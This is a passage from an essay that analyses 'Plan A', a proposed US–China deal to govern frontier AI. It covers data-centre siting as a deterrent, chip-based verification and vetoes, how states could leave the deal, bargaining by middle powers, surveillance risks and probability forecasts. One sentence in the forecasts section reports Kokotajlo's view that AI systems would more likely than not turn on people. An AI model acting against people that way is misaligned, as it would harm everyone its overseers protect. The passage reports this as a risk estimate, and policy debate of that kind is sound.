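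The choice of site matters most if all frontier AI development happens in one place. *5 Plan A scenarios* considers this arrangement, which would make monitoring easy. But whoever physically controlled the site would have great power over the other states, so states would probably dispute its location.

Plan A instead puts new data centres where a rival could easily seize them. China would build its centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to take the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips to prevent their capture. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Siting the centres this way is meant to stop either side from using the extra chips in a new race. The two hosts would receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy, but they would also become the first targets in a crisis.

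The critic of Plan A warns that a government might trigger this destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If, for example, losing the data centres cut American output by 40 percent and Chinese output by 20 percent, China would be poorer, but the ratio of its output to America's would rise by a third. The warning signs would also be less clear than in a nuclear crisis, because radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas experts might disagree about whether a rival's research was about to produce superintelligence.

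Control of the checks also depends on who designs the equipment. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a US government AI centre and industry lead a consortium to develop verification technology, and that the United States also extend its lead in AI. Such a consortium could make the technology available sooner, but China would have reason to suspect hidden weaknesses in an American design.

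Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, which would give each a motive to make it secure. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and a chip would work only if both processors agreed. Countries outside the two blocs could trust that design too, but their protection would depend on the blocs remaining rivals and not colluding.

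#### Votes and vetoes

Plan A has no formal voting rule for disputes between states. In one example from the scenario, a practice is banned when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. Kokotajlo says his team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The critic thinks the omission is hard to fix, because neither the United States nor China would want other countries to have the deciding vote.

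Suppose the United States has 45 votes, China has 30, and all other countries vote as a bloc with 25. If a decision needs more than half the votes, any two can outvote the third, so the smallest bloc has as much power as the largest. If that bloc splits into groups of 13 and 12, the United States can win with any one partner, and the others can outvote it only by all voting together. Small states would gain a lot by staying united, and the great powers would have a strong incentive to divide them.

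Aarne and Petrie's basic design for rules built into chips would give every major state or bloc a veto over new rules. The veto would make it hard for one state to misuse the system, but it would also let the state most willing to take risks block any new safety rule. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and a majority could extend it if the members could not agree on changes.

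That safeguard would not work with only two members, because a majority would require both. Either the United States or China could then demand concessions by threatening to refuse an extension. With a third member, any two could keep the existing rules in force. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one such seat to give them a reason to cooperate. The great powers might also need the smaller states in that seat for the safeguard to work.

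#### Leaving the agreement

States would also differ in how easily they could leave an agreement. If the agreement relied only on verification, a member could withdraw at once by refusing further checks. If the rules were built into its chips, it would have to make or buy chips without them. Aarne and Petrie note that states able to produce chips independently could do this gradually, giving others time to react. A country that imported all its chips could announce its withdrawal but would still be bound by the rules in its hardware.

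If the chip supply chain were dispersed so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone, this dependence would be more equal. But the United States and China would also have to stop trying to become self-sufficient.

No design would remove the need for trust. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that states would still have to trust the first declarations of compute and the bodies that settle disputes.

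### What other countries could demand

Other countries will get better terms if the great powers need their consent. Alexander thinks including them in Plan A is "a nice gesture" rather than a necessity, because no other country can do much with AI. Under the plan, they would accept the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of future wealth, but would have little real say. The draft treaty implies that they matter more, because it estimates that without worldwide enforcement, a pause by the United States and China would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

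Middle powers could strengthen their position by building frontier AI together. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) finds that they could probably gather enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, though they would need much more investment to keep up afterwards. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. A researcher born in France who works in California counts towards that total, so it includes people these countries might attract but do not yet have.

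Even if such a project never reached the frontier, it could raise the price of its members' consent. Let *v* be the value to a country of staying outside an agreement and *c* the cost of accepting its rules. The country will join if

*b* + *s* ≥ *v* + *c*,

where *b* is the benefit that members offer it and *s* is the harm from sanctions if it refuses. If *v* is 3 and *c* is 1, the great powers can win its consent with benefits worth 4 or with sanctions that would cost it 4. With the benefits it ends up with 3, as well off as it was outside. Under the threat of sanctions it ends up with −1. It signs in both cases, so a long list of members would not show that an agreement had treated them well.

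If a joint AI project raised *v* to 5, the great powers would have to offer benefits or threaten sanctions worth 6. Countries that control part of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, have a similar advantage because the agreement depends on their factories. Kokotajlo expects Plan A eventually to include every country with a major AI programme or part of that chain. Countries with neither have the weakest claim to be included, although they include many of the poorest.

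For those countries, the form of the benefit may matter as much as its size. American controls have shown that a supplier's government can cut off both models and chips. The irrevocable sharing that Aarne and Petrie describe would protect these countries better. The great powers might resist it because they could no longer punish a breach by taking the model away.

### Protection against domination and repression

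A system that can check all large-scale computing might help governments control their own citizens. The critic in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that the optical taps in Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly everything people sent to AI models. If people come to use AI for business, politics and private advice, that access would reveal more about them than telephone records do.

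Plan A would protect some of this traffic by forbidding companies to retain it. But the critic reports that full protection would cover only the computing power of 100,000 H100s worldwide. Another 100 million would have partial protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. At those limits, about one millionth of the total would be fully protected. Plan A would also forbid releasing the weights of new frontier models, so people could not avoid monitoring by running one on their own computers.

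Kokotajlo replies that the plan would still work without the ban on open weights and with a much larger protected share. He also thinks surveillance would be worse in most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. Alexander rejects the comparison of chip regulation to a "global panopticon" in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

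Promises of privacy would be harder to enforce than limits on training. The United States has a strong interest in checking whether China is secretly training a forbidden model, but much less in whether Beijing respects Chinese citizens' privacy. China has just as little reason to protect Americans' privacy from Washington. The critic points out that Plan A has elaborate deterrents against leaving the deal but nothing comparable to stop a government from dropping the privacy rules.

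A neutral data centre would give governments much less information to misuse than a tap that carried readable text. Aarne and Petrie add that chip rules should apply only to specialised AI hardware, never to personal devices, and that a chip's owner should always know what it reports and be able to refuse to share it. But in a country without independent courts, an owner who refused might go to prison.

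They also suggest that chips could always allow a basic level of computing, including the use of models that the authorities had once approved. No later government could withdraw this permission. The guarantee would protect citizens and small states from a complete shutdown, but would also preserve access to a model found to be dangerous after its approval.

A government has less reason to use an off-switch that would also hurt itself. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers Plan A's threat of mutual destruction to a system that lets a few powers switch off people they dislike while exempting themselves. According to Mowshowitz, Buterin notes that two to five actors could each trigger a shutdown under Plan A, but that it would hit everyone.

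Aarne and Petrie propose another protection, in which a chip works as long as any one of several major states has licensed it, so that one hostile government could not disable a country's chips. But this would weaken enforcement, because a country caught cheating would need only one friendly licensor to keep its chips running. It also would not help a small state if all the licensors agreed to punish it.

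The writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, considers these protections inadequate. He accepts that the plan's aims are anti-authoritarian but calls its proposals deeply authoritarian, and he does not believe AI is dangerous enough to justify them. Much of this dispute is about how soon superintelligence might arrive. Worldwide monitoring of AI would be a heavy burden for little safety if superintelligence is decades away or impossible, but if it is a few years away, leaving development unmonitored could also concentrate power, in the hands of whoever built it first.

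### What forecasts and exercises can show

Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He also thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If the risk of catastrophe without Plan A is 50 percent, those odds of adoption would lower the overall risk to between 43 and 48 percent. Even people who consider the plan a great improvement should therefore expect it to help only a little on average, because it will probably not happen.

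These numbers show what the authors believe, but they are hard to test. If nothing like Plan A happens, that will be only weak evidence in favour of a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance over one who gave it 20 percent, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.24 to 1. People might also disagree about whether a weaker deal counted as "something like it". The authors have spent a year on the plan, so they may be too hopeful about it, or they may know its prospects better than anyone else.

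Forecasting whether states will sign an agreement is also different from forecasting who would gain from it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the outcomes in detail, including growth rates, jobs and the spread of AI among countries, but it does not give a probability for each one. It calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments behave as the authors expect them to in reality. The happy ending is therefore weak evidence of how a real agreement would distribute power.

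Aarne and Petrie use a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to the draft treaty, 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such surveys can show how much danger researchers see, which is relevant to whether governments should want an agreement. But AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether China would admit inspectors or how a treaty would affect Brazil, so diplomats and economists would be better to ask about those questions.

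Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and respond to one another's moves, can test how an agreement might work in a crisis. The AI Futures Project offers one to outside groups. Such an exercise could show whether two teams read the same rule differently, or whether a team with a veto used it to demand something unrelated to AI. It could not reliably show how often governments would do either, because the players risk nothing and the designers decide what each team knows.

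Organisers could test directly whether verification makes players more willing to sign by running the same game with good inspections for some groups and poor ones for others. This would take many games. If seven of ten groups signed with good inspections and four of ten with poor ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Buterin suggests that people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become could agree in advance on which events would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology could accept this because they would not expect the slowdown to happen, while those who fear AI would accept it because they think it will. Two governments could make the same deal and use verification to confirm whether some of these events had happened. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour such a deal, because developers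 have already rushed ahead despite many events that people once considered obvious warning signs.
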